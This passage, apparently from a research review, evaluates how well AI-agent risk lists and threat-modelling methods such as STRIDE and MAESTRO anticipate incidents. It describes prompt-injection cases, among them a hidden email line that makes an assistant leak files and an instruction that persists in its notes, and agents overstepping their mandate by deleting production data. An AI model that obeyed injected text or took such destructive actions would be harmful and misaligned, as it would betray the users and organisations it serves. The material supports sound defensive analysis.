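Part of the difference between 24 and 99 comes from dates. Seven of the 24 entries from He and colleagues have 2026 numbers, which leaves 17 to compare with Microsoft's 99. He and colleagues also applied stricter rules, but those cannot account for the rest of the difference, because only 36 entries remained before the further exclusions, once entries using "MCP" in other senses had been removed.

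The paper's search or first filter evidently missed relevant entries. The dataset omits CVE-2025-6514, in the program mcp-remote, and CVE-2025-49596, in the official MCP Inspector, although the paper mentions both. It also omits a command injection flaw, described by Kennedy, in a popular server for the design tool Figma. The 24 cases are therefore better treated as a sample of the MCP vulnerabilities from the period than as a full count. Without Microsoft's list, nobody can tell how much of the remaining difference comes from a looser definition of "MCP-related".

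The counts are more similar for the type of flaw. Command injection and remote code execution make up 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%. Girnus and colleagues put injection at over 60% of MCP flaws, and Kjoelen reportedly attributes about 60% to command injection alone. The counts differ more on severity. Of the 24 cases, 21 (88%) are rated high or critical, compared with 38% of Girnus and colleagues' MCP entries, partly because their percentage includes entries without a severity score.

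The number of CVE entries also depends on how people divide up a problem. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces ten CVE entries in various products to a single design choice in MCP. A safety team might reasonably count these as one lesson, but a team that installs patches would need to know about all ten.

### Larger collections and code scans

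The largest collections of advisories from 2026 cover one product, the agent framework OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories by the part of the architecture and the kind of misplaced trust involved. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) starts from 602 advisories, published between 31 January and 15 May. By contrast, *ASTELD* (2026) cites public trackers that list just over 100 advisories and just over 10 CVE entries for the framework's first five months of wide use. Such totals can be used to compare the security of two frameworks only if both were counted by the same rules.

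Suwansathit and colleagues found that several flaws in OpenClaw combine into a complete path from a model's tool call to running code on the host machine, and that this path requires no login. An analyst can see the path only by following the connections between components, because a list of separate CWE types would not reveal it.

Other researchers have scanned code directly instead of waiting for flaws to be reported. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran automated analysis on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python and found at least one potential weakness in 191 of them (86%). Many such findings may be harmless in practice. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and report that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it identified were exploitable. The two teams used different tools, so the 4.1% rate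 can't be applied to the 191 servers, but it is a good reason not to treat 86% as the share of servers that an attacker could break into.

### Failures that rarely receive a CVE

All of these collections depend on somebody identifying a flaw in a product, and people can disagree about whether something is a flaw. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports three vulnerabilities in software for agents. Two received CVE numbers, but Microsoft rejected the third, saying the software was working as intended. The CVE register therefore includes only two of the three.

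Indirect prompt injection often falls into this gap. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) identified 95 MCP tools as vulnerable to it. A tool counted as vulnerable if an outsider could control a source of text, the tool retrieved that text in realistic use, and the text reached the model in a form that could still act as an instruction. For safety, the study placed a harmless marker in the outside source and substituted the attack text only within a contained copy of the system. A tool that reads email exactly as its developer intended could meet all three conditions, and there might be no faulty line of code to patch.

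Helmet similarly argues that in several of the largest MCP-related breaches, including ones involving GitHub and Atlassian, the systems worked as designed, but their designers had not allowed for models confusing data with instructions. Helmet sells monitoring for MCP, so it benefits from the view that patching is not enough. But Suwansathit and colleagues describe a case that supports that view, in which a malicious OpenClaw add-on delivered its attack through the text given to the model and bypassed the framework's controls on running commands.

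Bad judgement by a model rarely receives a CVE, but users describe some cases on forums and issue trackers. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on Reddit discussions and GitHub issues about OpenClaw instead of advisories. These cover misconfigurations and unexpected agent behaviour, and the paper reports that CWE categories sometimes needed a further, agent-specific explanation. Such user reports are harder to verify than an advisory with a patch, but they include problems that users encounter and have no exploit to demonstrate.

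Comparing methods of listing risks on CVE entries alone would therefore favour those that find coding flaws. A checklist with one instruction, to validate every input before it reaches a command, a file path or a parser, would match 18 of He and colleagues' 24 cases, and someone who knew nothing about AI could write it. The same checklist would have done little to prevent the Replit deletion.

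## How to test whether a list anticipated an incident

Kumar and colleagues matched OWASP's ten categories for agents to all 451 registry records that they considered within the list's scope. They built the mapping as an index for finding records and warn that its "coverage is not independent validation", so 100% coverage isn't strong support for the list and doesn't show that it helped anyone prevent an incident.

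### How the registry reached full coverage

Before calculating coverage, Kumar and colleagues excluded 36 of the 487 records as out of scope. Most of these were failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI. If the 36 had counted as misses, coverage would have been 451/487, or about 93%. Excluding them was reasonable because OWASP wrote the list for software agents, but a coverage figure means little without the number of exclusions.

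The remaining 451 records have 964 labels, an average of 2.14 per record, and 350 of these records have more than one label. In 271 records, at least one label comes from a curator's earlier decision. Another 175 have only labels that follow from written rules, and in the remaining 5 the team overrode the rules.

Some of the rules are very broad. The rule for "tool misuse" covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely but stays within its privileges. The rule for "rogue agents" covers harmful or deceptive behaviour outside the agent's intended function or authorised scope, including cases where an attacker operates the agent. An agent that does damage with a tool has either stayed within its permissions or gone beyond them, so these two rules alone cover most of what can happen. A third category covers cases where people act on an agent's wrong output. Since the registry's admission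 rules had also already excluded events that involve nothing specific to agents, it would have been surprising if any record had fit none of the categories.

The mapping also ignores dates, and an incident that helped to shape an entry will naturally fit it. OWASP published the ten categories on 9 December 2025, while the registry's records go back to 2022 and include EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, both from mid-2025. OWASP knew about such events when it wrote the list. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) notes that the entry on goal hijack gives EchoLeak as an example, and that the one on rogue agents describes an agent deleting production data.

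Kumar and colleagues advise against using the registry's label counts to settle claims such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents", because the categories overlap and many labels come from rules. Their advice is sound, since rewording one rule could change which category comes first without any new incident. However, the registry's own website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), suggests that the data could settle such a claim.

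Researchers can also reach full coverage by changing the list. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) maps 8,356 generated risk scenarios, 11 failure cases and 222 workplace incidents to an existing taxonomy. It then extends the taxonomy to include common themes among the items that did not fit, for a total of 15 categories and 44 sub-categories. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, likewise revised their categories while reading 499 incidents. This is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but, as with the 12 failure types of Wang and colleagues, its fit to the cases used to build it doesn't show how well it anticipates new ones.

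### Four measures

Four simple measures make a claim of coverage easier to judge:

- Coverage = incidents that match at least one entry ÷ all incidents in scope
- Dated coverage = incidents that match at least one entry published before they happened ÷ all incidents in scope
- Labels per incident = all matches between entries and incidents ÷ all incidents in scope
- Share of entries matched = entries that match at least one incident ÷ all entries on the list

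Suppose a company checks its office assistant against an invented list of six entries. Five of them date from March 2025:

- Prompt injection: text in incoming mail may act as an instruction, so a person should approve any company file that the agent sends outside.
- Excessive permissions: the agent may be able to do more than its task requires.
- Altered tools: somebody may tamper with a tool after the company has installed it.
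- Model theft: somebody may copy the model.
- Overload: somebody may flood the agent with requests.

The sixth, added in October 2025, concerns forged messages. It warns that an agent may obey a message that falsely claims to come from another agent, and recommends checking digital signatures. The company then has five incidents:

| Date | Incident | Matching entries |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A hidden line in an email makes the assistant send out the price list | Prompt injection; excessive permissions |
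| June 2025 | Asked to remove duplicate customers, the assistant empties the live table | Excessive permissions |
| July 2025 | The assistant, whose job includes paying invoices, pays one because of a forged approval from another agent | Forged messages |
| November 2025 | An altered calendar tool copies the assistant's mail to a stranger | Altered tools; excessive permissions |
| December 2025 | The assistant confuses two clients with the same name and sends one the other's contract | None |

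Four of the five incidents match at least one entry, so coverage is 80%. The entry on forged messages appeared three months after the July payment, so only three incidents count toward dated coverage, which is 60%. The six matches average 1.2 labels per incident. Four of the six entries (67%) have matched an incident, and the entries on model theft and overload have not.

Now suppose the list had also included, since March, the entry "the agent may do something its owner does not want". Coverage and dated coverage would both rise to 100%, labels per incident to 2.2, and the share of entries matched to 5/7, or 71%. But the company would have learned nothing about how to build its assistant. A high number of labels per incident can be a sign of such catch-all entries, although some incidents do involve several failures.

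Dated coverage should use the date the incident happened. The registry organises its records by when each event became public, which can be months later. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian health data portal in June 2026, but the public heard about it in September. A list published in August would seem to have anticipated the incident if we used the disclosure date. Even the incident date is a lenient cutoff, because a team needs time to read an entry and build a safeguard.

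The share of a list's entries that match incidents shows how much of the list the evidence has tested. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, 22 of 24 risk types occurred among the matched incidents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) had a model label 100 mentions of AI risk from companies' annual reports without showing it the paper's ten categories, and found no theme that the categories lacked. But four of the ten never appeared in the sample, so the exercise provided no evidence for or against them. The share of entries matched should always come with the number of incidents, because a larger sample might have included the missing categories.

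### A four-step scale

None of these measures distinguishes a vague entry from a useful one. A score for each match can do so:

| Score | What the list contains | Example for the emptied customer table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No entry that fits | A list that covers only attacks |
| 1 | A broad category | "Excessive permissions" |
| 2 | The mechanism | "The agent may misread a clean-up request and delete live records" |
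| 3 | The mechanism, with a safeguard that would have stopped the incident | The same sentence, with advice to let the agent work only on a copy |

Each incident gets the highest score of any entry published before it. A score of 2 or 3 can reasonably count as anticipation, since an engineer who knows the mechanism can usually think of a safeguard. In the invented example, the price list scores 3, the altered tool 2 and the emptied table 1. The forged approval scores 0 because its entry came too late, and the misdirected contract also scores 0. The list therefore anticipated two of the five incidents, or 40%, and offered an adequate safeguard for one. The catch-all entry would raise the contract's score to 1 but wouldn't change either result.

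The approval step recommended as a defense against prompt injection might also have caught the misdirected contract, if the person approving it had noticed the wrong name. Safeguards often work against failures that nobody had in mind when recommending them. The incident still scores 0, because the scale measures what a reader could have learned about the failure from the list. A team choosing safeguards would want to record this benefit separately.

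Giving an entry a 3 requires a judgement about what would have happened if its advice had been followed. Clear instructions reportedly failed to stop the Replit agent, so an entry that recommended only clear instructions would score 2 at most. Changes made after an incident can help with this judgement. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. An earlier entry that recommended this separation would probably score 3.

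Lists organised by type of harm will rarely score above 1. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. "Loss of data" correctly describes the emptied table, but it would apply equally to a disk failure and does not show which of the assistant's actions to restrict.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes people see an outcome as more predictable than they would have judged it beforehand. It is a particular problem here because the scorer already knows what happened. Someone who has just read about the forged approval may see an entry on "untrusted input" as a clear warning, although a developer reading it a year earlier might have thought of malformed files or hostile web pages.

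*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that a lack of archived records from past projects may increase hindsight bias. Anyone scoring a list should therefore use an archived copy of the version that was current before the incident, and quote the words that justify the score. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on biased writing in news, does not count a retrospective account as hindsight bias if it acknowledges the uncertainty that existed at the time. Similarly, a scorer could write down which failures and safeguards each entry describes before reading about any incidents. If the forged approval is not among the failures noted under "untrusted input", the scorer has good reason to give a 1.

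Gaps in incident reports make the problem worse. Where reports did not establish whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues imagined the worst case and coded that. This was workable for their purpose, but a scorer who fills gaps this way could easily invent the detail that makes an entry fit the incident.

### Disagreement between coders

Careful coders can still reach different conclusions. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, corrected for chance: κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance.

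The invented example has 6 entries and 5 incidents, which makes 30 possible matches, and the first coder marked 6 of them. Suppose a second coder differs on two decisions, matching the misdirected contract to excessive permissions but not matching the altered calendar tool to that entry. The second coder also marks 6 matches, and the two agree on 28 of the 30 decisions, so Pₒ is 0.93. Each marks a fifth of the possible matches, so Pₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then about 0.79, which researchers commonly describe as substantial agreement. Yet the first coder reports coverage of 80% and the second 100%, so a study of coverage should give each coder's coverage figure as well as kappa.

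The closest published parallel to the four-step scale is in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), in which two assessors rated security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one step of each other in 29. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the weights. When scoring anticipation, though, a one-step disagreement can determine whether a list gets any credit, because the threshold lies between 1 and 2. The assessors tended to disagree when documentation described a control but they found no concrete evidence of it, and they settled unclear cases by choosing the lower score. Choosing the lower score would also suit risk lists, since hindsight tends to push scores up.

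High overall agreement between coders can hide low agreement on a single category. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents, reports a kappa of 0.76 between two coders overall but 0.17 for the category on protections against conflicts of interest. Agreement also depends on what coders have to decide. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people coded 150 incidents involving children, and their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on the type of failure. Judging whether a list anticipated an incident requires coders to decide how the system failed, which is the harder of the two judgments.

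Raters can agree more closely when they have few categories and detailed rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for four types of root cause, measured on 31 production incidents at a service that runs AI models. The raters had first tested their rulebook and revised it where they disagreed. The causes of these incidents were also probably easier to establish than the cause of an agent incident described in a news story.

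### Why methods are harder to check than lists

Anyone with an archived copy of a list can check what it contained on a given date. Testing whether a method such as STRIDE or STPA would have anticipated the Replit deletion requires reconstructing the analysis that somebody could have done with it in June 2025.

The public record seldom has enough detail for this test. The analyst would need to know which tools the agent had, which permissions came with them and which actions needed a person's approval, but the registry's field for tool access is empty in every entry. Li and colleagues, who borrowed ideas from safety engineering, also could not examine a system's components, functions or control actions using public data.

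An analyst who fills in the missing parts of a system diagram after an incident will tend to include the part that failed. Before the Replit incident, a diagram of the agent might have shown only a box marked "database". One drawn today would almost certainly show an arrow from the agent to the live database, and the method would appear to have revealed the risk.

A fairer test would ask several analysts who have not heard about the incident to apply the method to a description of the system as it was beforehand. If 3 out of 10 list the failure, the method's score for that incident is 30%, with a wide margin of error. A risk analysis that the company wrote before the incident would be better still, but companies rarely publish them. Until such evidence exists, comparing the coverage of a list published before the incident with a method's reconstructed results would be unfair. The reconstruction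 benefits from hindsight, while the list has to cover many kinds of system and cannot mention the particular database that an analyst would have seen.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The largest comparison of frameworks for agent security, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses no incidents. The team wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to find threats to each part. The model had to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems that keep no memory between requests. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with a certification in agentic AI did the initial review, and the team organised the results into 193 main threats.

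Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on each threat, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure. They count a threat as covered if it scores at least 2. The ranking changes if only a 3 counts:

| Framework | Threats scored 2 or 3 | Threats scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance for agents (five documents) | 65.3% | 14.5% |
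| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services employees | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP leads on both measures, but its guidance includes a direct countermeasure for only 28 of the 193 threats. When only direct countermeasures count, ATLAS moves from fourth place to second, ahead of two frameworks that offer general advice on more threats. ATLAS's score may also be out of date, because Nguyen and colleagues cite the spring 2025 release and MITRE added its agent-specific techniques that September.

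According to the paper's abstract, no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. This cannot be correct, because one framework covers 65.3% of all threats and so must cover more than half of those in at least one category. The intended claim may have been that there is no category in which most frameworks offer meaningful guidance, which is the explanation given in the paper for one of its charts.

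The study therefore tests 16 lists against another list. Nguyen and colleagues state that their threats are plausible and need not correspond to observed attacks. A framework loses points for omitting a threat that may never occur, and it gets no credit for covering a real incident missing from the model's list. The focus on multi-agent systems also leaves out much of what went wrong in recorded incidents. The Replit deletion, for instance, required only one agent. One of the five threats on which every framework scored 1 is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which is too vague for anyone to write a specific countermeasure. The 65.3% figure is useful to a team looking for guidance on multi-agent systems, but it does not estimate how many incidents OWASP's documents anticipated.

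### Twenty-three sources and 30 incidents

Zhao and colleagues do use real incidents, but for a different purpose. They study how much a company can learn from existing logs about the risk of changing an agent it already runs. They reviewed 85 papers and reports to decide which features of agents to focus on. Two language models from different families then coded 20 characteristics in 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks and in 30 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The incidents come from 2025 and 2026 reports and involve agents that use tools.

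Zhao and colleagues selected six characteristics, including approval gates, long sequences of steps, and memory or tools that several agents share. Each had to appear often in the sources or the incidents, still cause risk despite current safeguards, and be something they could prove a result about using their framework. They acknowledge that the last requirement is partly circular, because they had designed the framework around these characteristics. They also chose the sample deliberately, not at random, so the frequencies are weak evidence about agent incidents in general.

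The coding shows that published lists and real incidents share some themes, which is much weaker than anticipation. Most agents that do useful work take a long sequence of steps, yet if a survey discusses long sequences and an incident involves one, the match would usually score 1. Some of the 23 sources date from 2026, too late to anticipate incidents from 2025. The language models' training data may have included accounts of the incidents, in which case the models could show a form of hindsight bias too.

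Other researchers could still turn this material into a proper test, because Zhao and colleagues have released the identifiers of the 30 incidents and the version of each source they consulted. Researchers could take the 690 pairs of a source and an incident, discard those in which the source appeared after the incident, and have people score the source's wording in the rest from 0 to 3. This would take far more reading than coding 20 characteristics, but it would show how many of the 30 incidents each source had anticipated.

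## Architecture-based methods

An analyst using an architecture-based method divides an agent into parts and considers a given set of threats for each part. In STRIDE the parts are the elements of a data-flow diagram, and in MAESTRO they are seven layers. The analyst can try both methods on the office assistant.

### Data-flow diagrams

A data-flow diagram shows where a system's data comes from, where it goes and what handles it on the way. It has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the developer's control, processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows are the arrows that connect the others. Security analysts add trust boundaries, dotted lines that separate parts they trust from parts they don't. In *Threat Modeling*, an account of Microsoft's own practice, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call these boundaries perhaps the most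 subjective part of the diagram.

They also give some rules for spotting an incomplete diagram. For example, every store needs a reader as well as a writer, and data cannot pass between a person and a store without a process to carry it. A first drawing of the office assistant might show strangers writing straight into the mailbox, which breaks the second rule. With the missing mail server added, the diagram has 28 elements:

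- 2 external entities: the employee and outside correspondents
- 4 processes: the mail server, the application that runs the agent, the model and the MCP server
- 4 data stores: the mailbox, the assistant's notes, the company files and the customer database
- 18 data flows: one in each direction between nine pairs of connected elements, such as the application and the model

One trust boundary clearly belongs between the outside correspondents and the mail server. It is less obvious whether to draw another around the model, and that choice affects much of what the analyst finds.

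### STRIDE

STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat. Each violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Kind of threat | What happens | Property violated | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody pretends to be someone or something else | Authentication | Entities, processes |
| Tampering | Somebody changes data or code | Integrity | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Somebody can plausibly deny an action | Non-repudiation | Entities, processes |
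| Information disclosure | Data reaches somebody who should not have it | Confidentiality | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | The system stops serving its users | Availability | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains permissions they should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

In the variant called STRIDE-per-element, the analyst checks only the combinations in the right-hand column. Checking every element for all six threat categories is slow, and *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) explains that some elements are more susceptible to particular threats.

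Those combinations come from experience with past flaws. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack traces the method to an unpublished analysis of CVE entries and of cases from Microsoft's security response centre. He says the table focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and does not claim that it applies everywhere. STRIDE-per-element therefore includes some threat-based knowledge. It probably also omits bad judgement by models, the main gap in the CVE register, because vendors can rarely patch it.

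A few rows of the analysis for the office assistant might look like this:

| Element | Kind of threat | Candidate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Outside correspondent | Spoofing | Somebody sends mail in a supplier's name |
| Employee | Repudiation | An employee who ordered a deletion blames the assistant, and the logs do not show who asked for it |
| MCP server | Spoofing | Another program on the network calls the server, which requires no login |
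| MCP server | Elevation of privilege | A file name contains a second command, which the server runs |
| Notes | Tampering | Somebody adds a standing instruction |
| Flow from application to model | Information disclosure | Customer records reach the outside company that hosts the model |

The row on notes shows a weakness of checking elements one at a time. An analyst might ask who can write to the notes, find that only the application can, and rule out the threat. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst examines each flow together with its source and destination, so the application writing to the notes and reading from them are separate interactions. Examining the first makes the analyst more likely to notice that the application copies text from strangers' emails. The second shows that this text later reaches the model as the assistant's own memory.

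Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, make the same argument for LINDDUN, a privacy threat method modelled on STRIDE. They say an analyst who looks at elements in isolation can miss threats that arise from an element's second role, and may record one threat three times, at the source, the flow and the destination. They support this with worked examples but did not count what analysts found. They mention reports that the interaction variant produces more threats, although its inventors meant it to produce fewer.

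### MAESTRO

Huang designed MAESTRO because he thought STRIDE gave too little help with AI-specific threats, such as poisoned training data, and with autonomous behaviour. The analyst sorts the system's parts into seven layers, goes through a list of threats for each layer, and then looks for threats that cross layers. The remaining steps are to rate the threats by likelihood and impact, plan safeguards, and put them in place and monitor them.

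| Layer | In the office assistant | A threat from the layer's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model behave maliciously |
| 2. Data operations | The notes, files and database | Somebody alters a supplier's bank details in a file |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The application's code and libraries | A library update contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that run the assistant | An attacker moves from one machine to the others |
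| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and dashboards | Logs expose customer records to staff who should not see them |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and any AI used for security | An attacker words a message so that an AI mail filter misses it |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, outside tools and other agents | Somebody manipulates the assistant into misusing its mail tool |

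The sixth layer cuts across the others. The seven lists contain 50 threats in total, and Huang adds five kinds that cross layers. In his example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4), puts malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), and so corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). In the office assistant, the malicious library (layer 3) could read the database password from the server's settings (layer 4) and copy the customer records (layer 2), while its activity looks normal in the logs (layer 5). An analyst who reviewed each layer alone might rate the library as a minor problem.

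Sorting threats into layers takes some judgement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses a protocol for payments by agents, had to set its own rules for this. It assigns a threat to layer 1 only if the threat depends on how the model behaves, and a change to a tool's description can belong to layer 2, 3 or 7, depending on what it affects. Under the first rule, the hidden line in the email would probably belong to layer 1, although Huang lists the resulting misuse of the mail tool under layer 7. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, discusses excessive permissions under layer 6 in one example and calls them a layer 4 issue in another. Such differences matter little within one analysis, since the safeguard is the same, but they make counts of threats per layer hard to compare between analysts.

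### Where the two methods differ

STRIDE is better suited than MAESTRO to finding problems with a particular connection. MAESTRO has entries for unauthorised access and for weak integration with other systems, but it doesn't require an analyst to check the assistant's 18 flows one by one. In STRIDE, the flow between the application and the MCP server has its own rows, so the missing login is hard to overlook.

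MAESTRO directs analysts to the model's training, the libraries inside the application and the dashboards that display its logs. None of these is among the 28 elements in the diagram of the running assistant, so an analyst working only from the diagram would have to think of adding them.

Bishop Fox applied STRIDE and MAESTRO to a hypothetical agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved suppliers and employees' travel profiles. STRIDE was enough for that version, because an ordinary program doing the same job would face nearly the same threats. Once the agent could buy tickets from outside vendors, Bishop Fox found MAESTRO more useful. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks, argues that STRIDE does not cover an agent's reasoning. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) starts by matching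 each main part of a web-browsing agent to a MAESTRO layer. These demonstrations are by people who had already chosen MAESTRO, so they are weak evidence that it finds more real problems than STRIDE does.

### Flaws at the boundaries

The best evidence for the architecture-based approach comes from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, which applied STRIDE to the agent framework OpenClaw. The researchers identified three main trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the agent calls its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two. They set aside repudiation and most denial of service, which source code review is poorly suited to find. The other four STRIDE threats became five categories of weakness because the researchers split tampering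 into tampering with the model's input and tampering with tool calls.

The team then wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026, and tested them once on 217 later ones. The new rules raised the share of later advisories detected from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. Across both periods, CodeQL with the new rules detected all 10 advisories about missing authentication and 24 of the 30 about command injection, so the approach can find unauthenticated interfaces and unsafe tool arguments.

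These figures somewhat overstate detection, because a warning anywhere in a file that the fix had changed counted as a detection. The researchers also checked 50 of the scanners' warnings about OpenClaw's current code and judged only 6 (12%) to be real problems. The results can't be attributed to STRIDE alone, because the rules came from earlier advisories as well as the five categories. But the split by date makes this study much closer to a test of anticipation than most studies of agent security, and the results are good evidence that flaws at these boundaries recur in recognisable forms.

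Architecture-based methods anticipate compromised components less consistently. Several of MAESTRO's lists include them, but an analyst using a data-flow diagram may see only a box marked "application" and not consider who wrote its libraries. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three diagram-based methods, none of which led them to identify a supply-chain risk, on a company's system that reads customers' emails and generates market reports.

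### Trusted and untrusted text in one channel

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared their results with OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. Nine of its categories applied to the system, and the STRIDE-based method led them to three: disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning of data or models, and excessive use of resources. They also found prompt injection with the other two methods, which cover it explicitly. The STRIDE-based method includes "evasion" attacks, in which somebody manipulates input to change a model's behaviour, and a more generous reader might have counted those as prompt injection. The study covers only one system and compares the methods with another list rather than with incidents.

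The office assistant example shows why STRIDE gives little help here. The diagram shows the flow from the application to the model as a single arrow, although the flow mixes trusted and untrusted text. An analyst checking that arrow for tampering would ask whether somebody could alter the data in transit. But in the price-list attack, the stranger was entitled to send the email, and every component delivered it unchanged. Elevation of privilege fits better, because the stranger ends up using the assistant's permissions, but an analyst would probably need to know about prompt injection already to see that.

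Published analyses often take this knowledge from other sources. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE labels to threats identified in earlier papers. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) combines STRIDE-per-element with attacks from ATLAS and OWASP to analyze a healthcare system. Both are reasonable ways to build a threat model, and they are good evidence that prompt injection can be classified under STRIDE. Because they started with known attacks, however, they provide very little evidence that STRIDE would help someone discover prompt injection.

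Trust boundaries can make the problem worse. The healthcare analysis drew eight and assumed that flows inside each one were secure. If an analyst assumed the same of a boundary containing the office assistant's application, notes and model, they would not examine the flow that brings last month's hidden instruction back to the model. Hernan and colleagues give the safer advice to spend less effort on internal flows but not ignore them, because the boundary may be in the wrong place.

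Narrow boundaries are sometimes deliberate. *MCP-in-SoS*, by Kumar and colleagues, treats the MCP server as the security boundary and leaves the effects of prompt injection on the model out of scope. This scope suits a search for coding flaws but excludes the price-list attack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a similar limitation in traditional code scanners, which correctly flag code that runs commands but miss that a model reading untrusted text chooses those commands.

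### Harmful actions by working components

When the assistant empties the customer table, every component may be working as specified. The employee has permission to change customer records, the application passes on a valid request, and the server and database carry it out. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes another threat-modelling method, criticises STRIDE's categories for leaving out who the actor is and whether the action was authorised.

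A determined analyst could still classify the deletion as an integrity failure. Hernan and colleagues define integrity to mean that data changes only "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", and emptying a live table by mistake is not appropriate. But an entry such as "tampering with the customer database" would score only 1 on the four-step scale, because it applies equally to an intruder's actions. A developer who read it might well respond by strengthening the login, which would not have prevented the deletion.

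MAESTRO is only slightly better in this respect. None of its 50 threats clearly describes an agent that misreads a legitimate request, and its entry on tool misuse concerns agents that someone has manipulated. Bishop Fox still identified such failures when it worked through layer 7. Its flight-booking agent might buy a ticket for the wrong employee, or choose the right day in the wrong year because later flights are cheaper. Bishop Fox suggests requiring an employee number and a year when a request is ambiguous. Working through the layers evidently prompted the analyst to think about mistakes, but another analyst with the same list could easily have considered only attackers.

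### Extending the diagram

Defenders of the approach can reply that these gaps come from the diagram, which analysts can extend. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of conference slides, divides an agent into zones that include its inputs, tools, memory and messages to other agents, and treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* similarly recommends treating the assembly of the model's input as a separate security boundary.

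For the office assistant, the analyst could replace the single arrow from the application to the model with five: the developer's instructions, the employee's request, incoming mail, tool descriptions and results, and notes. Each arrow would be labeled with its provenance, meaning who wrote the text, and each tool with its delegated authority, meaning whose permissions it uses and for what task. The analyst could then find the price-list attack fairly easily by asking whether a stranger's text can lead to an action with the employee's permissions. The labels show where the developer needs a safeguard, such as approval before a file leaves the company, but they don't provide protection themselves, because the model still receives all the text together.

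The most systematic version of this reply is a taxonomy from September 2026. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and sorted the threats into 32 families. Each family has four kinds of label: the surface, or part of the system, that it affects; the boundary through which it enters or spreads; the security property it violates; and the agent architectures in which researchers have tested it. The first three might apply to the office assistant as follows:

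| Event | Surface | Boundary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant send out the price list | Reasoning and planning | Agent and environment | Interaction and trust integrity; confidentiality |
| The instruction stays in the notes | Memory and knowledge | Agent and environment | State and knowledge integrity |
| The assistant empties the live table | Action and tools | Human and agent | Action and authorisation integrity |

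These properties raise questions that STRIDE omits. "Interaction and trust integrity" requires the agent to treat text according to where it came from and what authority it carries. "Action and authorisation integrity" requires the agent to act within its delegated authority, which should lead an analyst to ask whether the employee had authorised the agent to delete live records.

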